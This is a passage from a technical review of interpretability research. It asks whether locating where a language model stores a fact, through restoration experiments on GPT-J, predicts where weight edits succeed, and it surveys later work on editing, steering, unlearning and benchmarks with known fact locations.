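*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar test for interpretability tools. An AI agent read a transcript of another model's behaviour and estimated whether a given edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. None of the three tools it was given for reading the model's activations improved its predictions. Those tools only read activations, so the result isn't evidence against ablation scores. But the design would suit ablation scores well, because it compares predictions with measured effects and includes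 a baseline that doesn't look inside the model.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a component's responsibility for an output shows where to change the model. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had completed correctly. They added random noise to the subject of each prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and restored the original outputs of a few MLP layers at a time. The more this restored the right answer, the more those layers seemed to carry the fact. They then edited one MLP layer's weights to make the model give a false answer.

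Restoration and editing success were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, the layer usually edited, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%.

Editing nearly always worked, which is one reason for caution, because it left little variation in success to explain. The average success score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. But restoration added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. It added the most when the goal was to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, the task most similar to the restoration test.

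Hase and colleagues conclude that the two experiments measure different things. Restoration shows where the information is in an ordinary run, while editing shows where a change can override it. In the preempting network, for example, forcing A2 from 0 to −1 reduces the output to 0, although A2 contributed nothing to the original output. A2 would therefore be a good place to edit, but we can't infer from this which unit produced the original output.

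Later work supports this distinction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best possible edits at random locations can work as well as adjusting the whole model, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour is located. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined mathematical sign errors in five models on two tasks. In every case, at least 70% of the errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers, but pushing the activations in a chosen direction changed between 4% and 93% of the answers. Phi had the most localised errors and was the hardest model to steer. However, a quarter of a model's depth is a coarse location, and a more precise one might have worked better.

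Localisation may still help make edits last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits were more robust when they targeted where the model retrieves a fact, which researchers identified by analysing the mechanism. Edits elsewhere could fail when the question's format changed or further training restored the fact. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), however, restricting further training to components localised beforehand changed the model's circuits more than unrestricted training did. The components that matter before training may not be the ones that need to change.

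These studies also have no independent record of where a model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean the localisation was wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by fixing which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model learns it. Researchers can then check a localisation method against a known answer, and test separately whether changing those parameters removes the knowledge.
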